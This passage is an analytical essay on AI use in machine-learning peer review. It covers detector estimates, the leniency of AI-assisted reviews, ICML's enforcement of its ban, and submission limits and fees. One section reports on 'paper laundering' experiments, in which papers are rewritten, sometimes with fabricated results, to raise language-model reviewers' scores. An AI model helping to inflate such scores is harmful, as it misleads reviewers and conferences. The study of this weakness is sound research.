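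Twenty-four papers is a small sample, and the reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Someone who pastes in a model's review may know less about the subject, or care less, and might have given a generous score even without AI.

Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026 seems to contradict the workshop's result, but it may not. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that AI-generated reviews scored fully AI-generated papers about a point lower than fully human-written ones. Emi's post, however, describes the lower scores as an average over reviews in general, so the one-point gap may not apply to AI-generated reviews in particular.

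Even if it does, the two results are compatible. The workshop's chairs compared two kinds of review of the same AI-written papers, whereas Pangram's comparison is between two kinds of paper. Average scores from Sharma and colleagues show both patterns at once:

| | Human-written review | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, as at the workshop. They also scored those papers 0.59 points lower than human-written papers, as Plagiarism Today reported for ICLR. These findings are compatible because a reviewer can score a weak paper too generously and still rank it below a better one.

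AI-assisted reviews may also favour AI-assisted papers. In the table, they scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, but human-written papers only 0.25 points higher. Sharma and colleagues tested this by comparing reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra advantage for AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to about 0.10, which could be due to chance.

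They then used one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, and compared the remaining reviews. When that review scored the paper 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. The gap disappeared for good papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they gained more than other papers from the AI-assisted reviews' general leniency towards weak work. This probably also explains at least part of the workshop's 1.38 points.

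*LLM-REVal* (2025) found favouritism in a simulation, where AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%. Choosing the most extreme pairs makes people more likely to disagree with the AI reviewers, so this comparison is weak evidence about ordinary papers.

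### From a kinder score to a different decision

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) gives the most direct estimate of how AI-assisted reviews affect decisions. It paired ICLR 2024 papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one paper in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. That paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if its scores were borderline. Some authors gained an advantage by luck, but the comparison doesn't show whether the papers that benefited were weaker than the ones they displaced.

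Area chairs seem to correct for some of the leniency of AI-assisted reviews. Sharma and colleagues report that 77.7% of human reviews and 73.8% of AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 agreed with the final decision. Among papers just below the threshold, AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had nearly always favoured a paper that ICLR rejected.

Area chairs also use AI to write meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews and recommend a decision. Up to 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 contained substantial AI-written text. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review was AI-assisted.

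That association doesn't mean the models made the decisions. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 230 of the papers, it recommended accepting only 19%, while ICLR had accepted 46.5%, so an area chair who followed its recommendations would have accepted fewer papers. Perhaps area chairs are more willing to use a model to write up an acceptance than a rejection, because authors read rejections more closely.

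### How many reviews do models write?

Pangram classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half. If every paper had four reviews and the fully AI-generated ones were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one and 20% at least two.

The main doubt about the 21% is whether it includes reviews that people wrote and AI only polished. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models polish human reviews from 2017 or earlier. Pangram labelled none of the originals as AI-generated or mixed, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished versions as AI-generated. Even if every human-written ICLR review had been polished this way, correcting for that error would lower the 21% only to about 19%.

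Reviewers who wrote their own notes and had a model expand them could account for more of it. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. Another detector, *Sem-Detect* (2026), which bases its estimate on a review's content, gave a very different breakdown for about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

| | AI-generated | AI-refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's model | 24% | 32% | 44% |
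| *Sem-Detect* | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows how the reviewers worked, so we can't tell from this comparison which detector is right. Both detectors flagged most reviews as involving AI, but the share that a model wrote outright could be anywhere from about one in twenty to one in four.

ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs only about those that both flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs then treated the result as one sign of a review's quality, as they would treat unusual brevity. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who had reached a reasonable judgement and used a model to write it up.

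### ICML's ban and who broke it

ICML 2026 was stricter. It banned some reviewers from using AI at all, and allowed others to use it to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. Every reviewer under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), the chairs describe how they enforced the ban. They checked for direct evidence that a reviewer had given the submission to a language model, and a person examined every flagged review. They did not use a general AI-text detector. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

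The check caught 506 reviewers, who had used AI in 795 reviews. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that depended on their reviewing. It also deleted the 795 reviews, and it removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews.

The chairs wanted to protect trust in the process and stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. But the 497 papers were rejected regardless of their own quality. At ICML's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. Area chairs also had to find new reviewers for papers that had lost a review.

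A survey after the conference suggests that the check missed most violations. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík and colleagues report 1,486 anonymous responses. They found that 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, while 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having the model draft part of the review or identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

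The survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught. They were about 4.5% of the reviewers under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, ICML caught roughly one violator in six. The share caught could be lower, because people may not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. Pangram classified only about half of the sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written.

Highly rated reviewers were overrepresented among the respondents, but correcting for this barely changed the results. Those who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, lack of time or uncertainty about the limits. One said a model may have influenced them "to change the final judgment." About three-quarters of those who used AI thought it had improved their reviews. The survey shows that reviewers hand over some of their judgement to AI, but their opinions are poor evidence of whether the reviews got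 better or worse.

### The randomised experiment

ICML also tested whether its two rules led to different decisions. Authors had agreed to let reviewers use AI on 16,877 papers. The organisers chose 1,686 of these papers at random and assigned them only reviewers who were banned from using AI.

| | AI banned | Limited AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
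| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that Pangram classified as human-written | 59% | 37% |

Scores, confidence and decisions were almost identical whether or not reviewers were allowed to use AI. Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher where AI was allowed, but about half of that difference disappeared once Dudík and colleagues accounted for review length. In a second test, they randomly assigned willing reviewers to one rule or the other and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores again barely differed, and area chairs saw no difference in quality.

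This experiment is better evidence than the observational studies because chance decided which papers fell under which rule. However, it measures the effect of the rule rather than of AI use, and many reviewers broke the rule. Going by Pangram's classifications, the ban changed how about 22% of reviews were written. If each AI-assisted review gave a score 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale, as Sharma and colleagues found for human-written papers, the average score without the ban would be only about 0.03 points higher on ICML's six-point scale. The experiment's margin of error was about 0.04 points, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

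The result fits less well with the acceptance boost that *The AI Review Lottery* found. Papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so allowing AI added about 0.8 AI-assisted reviews per paper. If each one raised the acceptance rate by 3.1 percentage points, the rate should have risen by about 2.6 points. It fell by half a point, with a margin of error of about two points. Either the boost at ICLR 2024 was partly due to other differences between the papers, or reviewers now use AI in ways that affect their scores less.

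The looser rule still forbade reviewers from letting a model judge the paper, and most seem to have complied. The experiment is therefore reassuring about limited help with reading and writing, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who paste in complete AI-generated reviews.

### Can a model's judgement replace a reviewer's?

Whether an AI-written review makes a decision worse depends on how well the model judges the paper. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared reviews by several models with human reviews of 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review in 2025. About a third were rejected papers, which earlier studies of ACL papers had mostly lacked.

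GPT-5.4 did best. With the most suitable instructions, its overall scores had a correlation of 0.276 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between human reviewers' own scores was only slightly higher, at 0.312. However, this comparison favours GPT-5.4, because the researchers compared each AI score with whichever human score was closest. Averaged over five sets of instructions, GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.18.

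The models did worse at matching the average human score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best ones missed it by about 0.7 points, while giving every paper 2.5 would have missed by 0.64. A conference could correct for a model that always scores papers too high, but not for reviewers who use different models and instructions without saying so.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined real ICLR 2026 reviews and new ones that they had models write. In their tests, AI scores correlated only weakly with human scores, at about 0.15, but the correlation between pairs of human reviewers at ICLR was similar, at 0.14 to 0.18.

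The more serious problem is that the models agreed with each other much more than human reviewers do, with a correlation of 0.49. Conferences ask for several reviews partly because one reviewer's mistakes tend to cancel out another's. If the models make the same mistakes, averaging their scores helps less.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each score has a correlation *c* with the quality that human reviewers collectively perceive, and any two scores have a correlation *r* with each other. The average of *k* scores then has a correlation with that quality of

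$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}}.$$

For human reviewers, take *r* = 0.15, which makes *c* about 0.39. Suppose also that a single AI score is just as good, so *c* is the same, but that *r* is 0.49:

| Number of scores averaged | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Replacing one human reviewer with a model would do little harm, but if all the reviewers used models, even ten reviews would be less informative than three written by people. Real reviewers may edit what a model gives them, which would reduce the loss.

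The written comments were also repetitive. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of the reviews that Baumann and colleagues had Claude write, while the most common phrases in actual ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1% of papers. In actual use, however, fully AI-generated ICLR reviews were only slightly more alike than the others.

Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score would be higher for the accepted one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. The gap partly reflects how ICLR makes decisions. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and area chairs who saw both may have trusted the human ones more.

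Other evidence favours AI reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. They note that two other recent comparisons, at medical journals, contradict each other.

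These findings can all be true, because a review can contain useful comments and still score the paper inaccurately. Baumann and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap in judgement may have narrowed. A carefully designed AI review also differs from one that a hurried reviewer pastes in without reading the paper. The second kind plausibly makes decisions worse, but no study has shown that conferences accept worse papers because of it.

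### Paper laundering

If reviewers rely on models, authors can try to tailor their papers to those models. Baumann and colleagues call this *paper laundering*, meaning automated rewriting that raises an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. They tested it on 60 ICLR 2026 submissions, using several rewriting and reviewing models. The rewriting added no new experiments but raised scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. It also made the papers more alike.

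The gain would be much smaller at a conference where only some reviewers use AI. If one of a paper's four reviews came from a model, laundering would raise the paper's average score by about 0.11 points. But so many scores fall close to the acceptance threshold that even this increase could change some decisions. Baumann and colleagues didn't test how human reviewers respond to laundered papers, so laundering might also lower the scores those reviewers give.

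Hatzel and colleagues object that the rewriting in this experiment changed more than style. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that some edits added interpretations the results did not support. In their own test, Hatzel and colleagues made changes ranging from cosmetic edits to fabricated results, and raised the scores of up to 35% of papers by a statistically significant amount. The two studies show that authors can raise AI reviewers' scores without doing better research, but not that authors have used this to get weak papers accepted.

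### Are good papers losing out?

Arbuzov and colleagues have the best evidence that good papers are becoming less likely to be accepted. They used ICLR's first-round ratings to estimate how much reviewers of the same paper agree, then simulated which papers would be accepted if those ratings decided acceptance. Their model defines a paper's quality as what its reviewers would agree on over many independent reviews, and it accepts 32% of papers each year.

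| ICLR | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Papers in the top tenth that are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 58.5% | 25% |

In a simulation of the first round of review, an excellent paper's chance of rejection nearly doubled in four years. Discussion and area chairs could still lead to acceptance for some of these papers. But authors often withdraw after low first-round scores, and by the model's estimate, about 256 of the papers withdrawn in 2025 were in the top quarter.

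AI-written reviews could be part of the cause. If they give weak and strong papers similar scores, excellent papers stand out less. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers, and it gave almost all of them a 6 or 7, whatever their quality. Real ratings also bunched together between 2023 and 2025, as the share of clear accepts fell from 12.0% to 7.8%.

However, the share of low ratings stayed near a third over those years. Lenient AI reviews should have reduced it. Arbuzov and colleagues think the new submissions may have been mostly middling papers, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high scores, but they can't tell which from their data.

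AI-written reviews can also be too harsh and harm good papers. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post about ICLR 2026, describes a promising paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. The post also mentions a reviewer who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Such cases may be uncommon, since the average AI-written review is kinder than a human one.

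The share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell most in 2027, by 5.4 percentage points. In the model, less agreement between reviewers accounts for only 0.7 points of that drop, fewer reviews per paper for 2.5 to 3.1 points, and ICLR's change from six possible ratings to four for most of the rest.

AI could be responsible for some of the loss from having fewer reviews, since it probably contributed to the increase in submissions that overloaded reviewers. But Arbuzov and colleagues didn't test that, and more reviews would recover only part of the loss. Matching the 2026 number of reviews per paper would have taken roughly another 50 working years and raised the share of deserving papers only from 58.5% to 60.8%. ICLR could have kept its more detailed rating scale regardless of how many papers it received.

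## Would submission limits and public author names deter weak papers?

Submission limits can stop one person from flooding a conference, but they do little about people who each submit one weak paper, and such people may account for much of the problem. ICLR 2026 papers with no reviewer among their authors did badly on average, and about 60% of them came from people with only one such paper. Limits also restrict honest researchers, and a submitter can get around some of them by using a colleague's name.

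### ICLR 2027's limits

For its 2027 conference, ICLR added two limits to its existing rules on reviewing and public names:

- Nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions.
- Nobody may be an author of more than one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs at least one paper accepted at any of 25 listed conferences and journals in AI, machine learning, language, vision and robotics.
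- The minimum reviewing duty rises to six papers for anyone on three or more submissions.
- ICLR publishes the authors' names after the decisions, even for rejected papers. It names the authors of withdrawn papers immediately.

ICLR flags excess papers when authors register their abstracts, and they can then choose which to withdraw before the full papers are due. (ICLR's call for papers lists these deadlines as September 18 and 25, later than the dates in the author guidelines.) If an author is still over a limit, ICLR desk-rejects papers at random until every author is within the limits.

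The reviewing duty stops growing at three submissions. Twenty papers need about 60 reviews, but an author of all 20 has to write only six, although some co-authors will have to review too. In 2025, ACL Rolling Review asked a volunteer nominated on several papers for four reviews per paper, up to a total of 16.

The chairs say ICLR wants to welcome newcomers, reward careful work and save reviewers' attention for papers likely to matter. They don't think 20 papers per person is reasonable, and find it hard to imagine how anyone could contribute meaningfully to that many. They set the limit that high because junior researchers in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor joins, and a lower limit at short notice might have hurt those researchers.

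Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. Many of them had acceptance rates well below average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The limit therefore affects very few people directly, though each may have dozens of co-authors.

The newcomer limit affects more papers. About 3,900 submissions to ICLR 2026 had no reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those, or 1,560, shared an author with another paper in the group. If these authors typically had two such papers each, the limit would have removed about 780 papers, or 4% of all submissions. Even removing all 1,560 would have cut the total by only 8%.

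### Who bears the cost

The chairs acknowledge that the newcomer limit will hurt some people with good work. An established biologist or statistician who has never published at a listed venue counts as a newcomer. So does a junior researcher with several sound papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. The chairs think this harm is smaller than the burden on everyone else if nothing changes.

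The limit also encourages *gift authorship*, naming as an author someone who did not contribute to the work. Adding a qualified reviewer to a newcomer's paper used to mainly create a duty to review, but it now lets the newcomer submit up to 20 papers instead of one. The chairs say they are monitoring for such arrangements and ask people to report them.

They chose the 20-paper limit partly to contain this problem, since one willing researcher can lend their name to at most 20 papers. ICLR also forbids adding authors after the abstract deadline, so nobody can save an excess paper by adding a qualified co-author later.

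A stronger deterrent is ICML's rule that abuse on one paper can lead to its authors losing all their submissions. A professor with ten good submissions would risk all of them by adding their name to a stranger's paper. Agarwal and colleagues urge group leaders to be vigilant about what they submit.

### Do public names deter anyone?

ICLR has always published authors' names on rejected papers. Its chairs think this is especially valuable now, because people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind their paper whatever the outcome.

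Authors seem to care about exposure, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's chairs found when they asked to publish confusing abstracts. But ICLR's submissions kept growing rapidly under the naming policy, so the prospect of being named is evidently not enough on its own to deter weak papers. It is also unlikely to worry people who have no reputation to lose or whose employers count only acceptances.

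Gift authors have more reputation to lose. An established researcher might quietly lend their name to a paper that is accepted, but would be embarrassed to appear on six incoherent rejected ones. Public names may therefore be most useful for enforcing the newcomer limit.

The policy is harder on beginners. A student's weak first paper stays online under their name, and ICLR does not allow anyone to delete it. If the student improves the paper and submits it elsewhere, the next reviewers can more easily find out who wrote it.

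TMLR is gentler. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* let authors decide whether to reveal their names after a rejection, and those who reveal them cannot submit a revised version. Desk-rejected papers never become public, according to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This spares beginners public embarrassment, but it also means that more than half of TMLR's submissions now carry no risk of it.

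### TMLR's quota

A fixed limit such as ICLR's counts a paper in full against every author, however many there are. CVPR's fixed limit is 25 papers, and the database conference VLDB allows 12 a year. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026), Nihar Shah, the TMLR editor who interviewed authors about their papers, instead proposes giving each author a yearly budget and deducting less from it for a paper with more authors.

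The simplest way to do this would be to split the cost evenly, so that each author of an *n*-author paper pays 1/*n*. But then an author could submit nine times as many papers by adding eight people who did nothing. Shah's basic rule reduces the cost more slowly:

$$f(n)=\frac{1}{H(n)},\qquad H(n)=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n.$$

The formula comes from a model of how readers assign credit. Other researchers have checked this model against surveys in several fields. In the model, the lead author of an *n*-author paper gets a share 1/*H*(*n*) of the credit. Adding names reduces how much each paper counts toward the lead author's submission limit, but it reduces their credit by the same proportion, so they can't gain more total credit than by submitting alone.

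Some organisers may find this too strict on large teams, so Shah also gives a general version:

$$f(n)=\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{H_{n,p}},\qquad \beta=\frac{N_1}{N_\infty},\qquad H_{n,p}=1+\frac{1}{2^p}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^p}.$$

Here *N*₁ is the number of solo papers an author may submit, and also the author's budget. *N*<sub>∞</sub> is the most papers an author can submit with any number of co-authors. Their ratio, *β*, is the minimum each paper takes from an author's budget, however many co-authors it has. The exponent *p* controls how quickly the rest of the deduction falls as co-authors are added, and a smaller *p* lets teams submit more papers.

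Organisers decide how many solo papers an author may submit and how many papers with a typical large team, and the rule's other values, including *p*, follow from those two limits. TMLR chose two solo papers or nine nine-author papers a year. The ratio is 9/2 = 4.5, which is more than *H*(9) = 2.83, so the basic rule would be too strict. The general rule removes the overall ceiling and sets *p* to about 0.54, which makes *H*<sub>9,*p*</sub> equal to 4.5.

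The table gives the cost to each author, with the number of such papers that a budget of 2 allows in brackets:

| Authors on the paper | Even split | Basic harmonic rule | TMLR's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
| 2 | 0.50 (4) | 0.67 (3) | 0.59 (3) |
| 5 | 0.20 (10) | 0.44 (4) | 0.32 (6) |
| 9 | 0.11 (18) | 0.35 (5) | 0.22 (9) |

TMLR doubles the submission budget for its reviewers and editors. Every author on a paper must have enough budget left, and desk-rejected papers count against it. This discourages submitting papers just to see what happens, but an honest beginner whose solo paper is out of scope loses half a year's budget. Shah suggests journals could return some budget for accepted papers.

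Shah acknowledges that the protection against adding names holds only when *p* is 1. At TMLR's settings, a lead author with eight added names could submit nine papers and earn 3.2 units of credit (9/2.83), compared with 2 from solo papers.

However, adding a co-author also uses some of that person's budget. Two solo authors who add each other to their papers use 2.4 units in total instead of 2. Padding the author list therefore helps only if the added people weren't going to use their own budgets at TMLR. An unscrupulous author might invent such people, but TMLR threatens lifetime bans for anyone who creates duplicate accounts.

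### Three authors under each rule

Consider a student with one solo paper, a professor with 25 five-author papers, and a newcomer with six solo papers written by a language model. Assuming that the professor is a qualified reviewer and that the co-authors have enough budget, each could submit this many:

| Rule | Student | Professor | Newcomer with AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR's 20-paper limit | 1 of 1 | 20 of 25 | 6 of 6 |
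| ICLR's newcomer limit | 1 of 1 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 6 |
| Basic harmonic rule, budget of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 25 | 2 of 6 |
| TMLR | 1 of 1 | 6 of 25 | 2 of 6 |
| TMLR, for its reviewers and editors | 1 of 1 | 12 of 25 | 4 of 6 |

The limits can hurt the student only on papers written with the professor. If the professor doesn't withdraw any of the 25 papers at ICLR, each has a 20% chance of being randomly rejected, and one of them may be the student's only submission. At TMLR, the student can't submit a joint paper at all once the professor has used up their submission budget.

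ICLR's newcomer limit would restrict the person with six AI-written papers the most, but only if they have never had a paper accepted at a listed venue. With one such acceptance, they could submit all six in return for writing six reviews, but the papers would need about 18 reviews. Someone who uses a model to write papers may also use it to write the reviews, so the reviewing requirement could make matters worse.

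Submitters can use borrowed names to get around the limits at both venues. At ICLR, one qualified co-author is enough to submit all six papers. At TMLR, the submitter would need four extra people on each paper, compared with ten under the basic harmonic rule. TMLR's more generous settings for teams therefore make cheating easier than the basic rule would, though it still takes more accomplices than at ICLR.

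None of these rules stops someone from sending the remaining papers to other venues, since each venue counts only its own submissions.

### Objections and fairer enforcement

The 20-paper limit drew a satirical petition, but more serious objections to submission limits predate the current surge in papers. In 2016 the software engineering conference ICSE announced a limit of three papers per author. Le Goues (2016), in *A reluctant ICSE submission cap post or, an exploration of primary sources*, used the conference's own figures to argue that the limit would achieve little.

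The chairs of the 2015 conference, which had no limit, had estimated that a limit of three papers per author would have blocked 34 of their 452 submissions, or about 8%. A reviewer with 18 papers would have had one or two fewer. Reviewers had given only low grades to 220 papers, so even if all 34 blocked papers were among them, 186 weak ones would have remained. Le Goues also noted that most authors had just one submission, so blocking a paper because of one prolific co-author could shut the others out completely.

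ICSE was growing slowly at the time, and its 2015 chairs had told colleagues not to panic about the workload. Reviewers now have much better reasons to want fewer papers. But Le Goues's point about where weak papers come from still applies, and the ICLR 2026 figures support it.

Cao, Li and colleagues argue in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that once more than three authors are involved, a conference can't always enforce a submission limit without hurting co-authors who did not exceed it. For example, if the limit is 20 and a professor submits 21 papers, each with a different student, one student has to lose a paper.

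A conference can at least avoid rejecting more papers than necessary. Suppose two professors each have 21 papers and share one of them. Rejecting the shared paper brings both down to 20, whereas random rejection would probably remove two papers. In general, organisers can set *x<sub>j</sub>* to 1 if they keep paper *j* and 0 if they reject it, then solve

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_j x_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\in P_i}x_j\le L\ \text{for every author } i,$$

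where *P<sub>i</sub>* is the set of author *i*'s papers and *L* is the limit. Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, tested this kind of selection on 11 years of ICLR data and reduced the rejections caused by limits by up to 19%. That is the best case, and this version of the problem ignores both the quality of the papers and whether a student loses their only one. Organisers could give extra weight to papers by people with no other submission.

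Letting authors choose which papers to drop may be better still. Shah cites evidence that authors rank their own papers fairly well, though co-authors often disagree. ICLR gives authors this choice by warning them before the deadline, and rejects papers at random only if they don't use it. But in a professor's group, the professor will probably decide whose paper to drop.

### Submission fees

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held together with its European counterpart ECAI in 2026, tried charging authors. Under IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a submission was free if none of its authors appeared on another submission. Every other submission cost $100, and the money was to support reviewers.

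The student in the example would pay nothing. The person with six AI-written papers would owe $600, and the professor and co-authors would owe $2,500. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese trade-press report on the closing session, describes the fee as starting with an author's second paper, which would lower each of these bills by $100. Three reviews of a paper take six to fifteen hours, so $100 is little compensation.

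The conference's program chair, Diego Calvanese, reported that 40% of submissions were exempt from the fee, up from about 25% in earlier years. Nobody was corresponding author on more than four accepted papers, whereas some people previously had eight or more.

IJCAI-ECAI (2026) received 6,342 submissions. MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, an unofficial listing, gives 5,404 for the year before, so submissions rose by about 17%, while submissions to ICML 2026 more than doubled. If the percentages apply to the IJCAI totals, exempt papers rose from about 1,350 to 2,540, and papers subject to the fee fell from about 4,050 to 3,800. We would expect this if the fee discouraged people from submitting several papers.

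But other explanations are possible. IJCAI also limited submissions per author, and Calvanese credited both measures with maintaining review quality. IJCAI used AI-text detectors and threatened to desk-reject papers written by language models, which could have discouraged the same people. The China Computer Federation had also downgraded the conference in its influential rankings. Chinese authors still submitted over 60% of the papers, but they might have sent even more without the downgrade. The yearly totals may also cover different tracks.

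Some of the rise in exempt papers might also come from authors leaving names off papers rather than submitting fewer. A professor on two student papers could avoid the fee by leaving their name off one. ICLR's newcomer limit creates the opposite incentive, to add a professor who did no work.

A fee is also harder for researchers with little money to pay. India had the highest share of exempt papers, perhaps because authors there were less able or willing to pay, though Leiphone suggests differences in academic culture as the reason. TMLR charges no fees.

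### Did the limits reduce ICLR's submissions?

ICLR 2027 received about 42,600 papers, more than double the year before, so the limits did not stop the growth, though they could have prevented some submissions. If they had cut the total by 8%, the upper estimate for 2026, ICLR would have received about 46,300 papers without them. A difference that small would not be noticeable amid such rapid growth. The effect may have been larger, because the chairs expected many more papers to lack a qualified reviewer in 2027.

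The limits might also explain part of the gap between the public count and the 60,000 submissions that Hiemstra reported. If Hiemstra's figure is for registered abstracts, some of the missing 17,000 could be papers over the limit that authors withdrew after ICLR flagged them. ICLR deletes papers withdrawn before the deadline, so outsiders can't check this. The public count includes only 1,682 desk rejections for all reasons, which suggests that random rejection under the limits removed at most 4% of papers.

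Hiemstra would rather conferences replace open submissions with invited speakers, partly to better represent women and researchers from low-income countries. That would end the surge in submissions, but an unknown student with a good paper could present it only if an organiser had heard of them.

ICLR could show how well its limits worked by publishing how many papers it flagged, how many their authors withdrew, and how many it rejected at random. Outsiders will be able to look for gift authorship once ICLR publishes authors' names, which it plans to do after announcing decisions on December 9. One warning sign would be an established researcher who appears on several papers with people they have never worked with.

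## Should AI-written papers be barred, disclosed or reviewed separately?

A submission limit applies to all papers, however they were written. Conferences could instead regulate the use of AI. The large ones all have rules on it, but none bars AI-written papers from its main track. They hold authors responsible for what they submit and, to varying degrees, ask them to disclose how they produced it. These rules guide honest authors but save reviewers little time, because someone still has to read papers from people who ignore the rules. Rejecting weak papers sooner would probably save reviewers much more time.

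### What authors may do and what they must disclose

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. It did not bar papers produced entirely by a model, as long as a human author was accountable for them. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for the 2027 conference, requires a section on AI use in every paper and lists the tasks that authors must mention there. NeurIPS (2026) asks for much less and tells main-track authors they are "welcome to use any tool they wish".

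| Conference | Permitted use of AI | Required disclosure | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | No task forbidden | Listed research tasks, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing proofs and interpreting results | Possible desk rejection for a substantial falsehood, plagiarism or misrepresentation |
| ICML 2026 | Help with writing and research | None, though ICML encourages authors to explain notable uses | Possible rejection of every paper by any author of a low-quality AI-generated one |
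| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Any tool | Only uses that are an important, original or non-standard part of the method | For plagiarism, rejection of all the authors' papers and notice to other conferences and the authors' institutions |
| ACL conferences | Language help, literature searches, text about known ideas, and new ideas that the authors develop themselves | Use for writing or coding, except proofreading and typing suggestions | Possible desk rejection for a misleading declaration, or retraction after publication |

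All four venues hold authors responsible for the whole paper, including anything a model plagiarised without their knowledge. Two also suggest how to prevent this. ICLR's sample disclosure mentions a manual literature search to check a model's ideas for plagiarism, and ACL Rolling Review tells authors who develop a model's idea to look for earlier work and cite it.

ICLR's disclosure list is oddly inconsistent. Taken literally, it requires authors to disclose that a model helped translate their own text, but only recommends disclosing that a model drafted parts of the paper from scratch.

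ACL's rules are the strictest, though they don't explicitly bar AI-written papers. They treat a model that supplies both the ideas and the text as a separate case, but specify only that a model cannot be a co-author. However, the ethics policy by Cahill and colleagues requires every human author to have contributed substantially to the research and to have drafted or critically revised the paper. Someone who typed one request and skimmed the result has done neither, so such a paper would have no eligible author.

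ICML relies on the threat of a penalty instead of requiring authors to declare AI use. Agarwal and colleagues list "AI slop" among abuses of peer review, alongside collusion, but do not define how bad a paper has to be to count. ICML's rules also seem to conflict. Its call for papers allows AI help with writing, but its ethics page requires authors to write the submitted paper entirely themselves. A chair could punish a careless AI-generated paper under either rule, but a careful author can't be sure what ICML permits.

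### Does it matter who wrote the text?

The case for judging a paper only by its results is that a correct proof or a useful method is worth the same to readers whoever produced it. A ban on AI text would remove some sound work and be hard to enforce fairly, since detectors often flag human prose that a model has polished and miss disguised AI text. Most of those wrongly flagged would probably be researchers writing in a second language.

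However, reviewers don't repeat the experiments, so they rely on somebody having run them and looked critically at the results. Judging only the result works best when it is easy to check, such as a proof whose every step a computer can verify, and worst when it is a table of numbers from an expensive experiment that nobody else will repeat.

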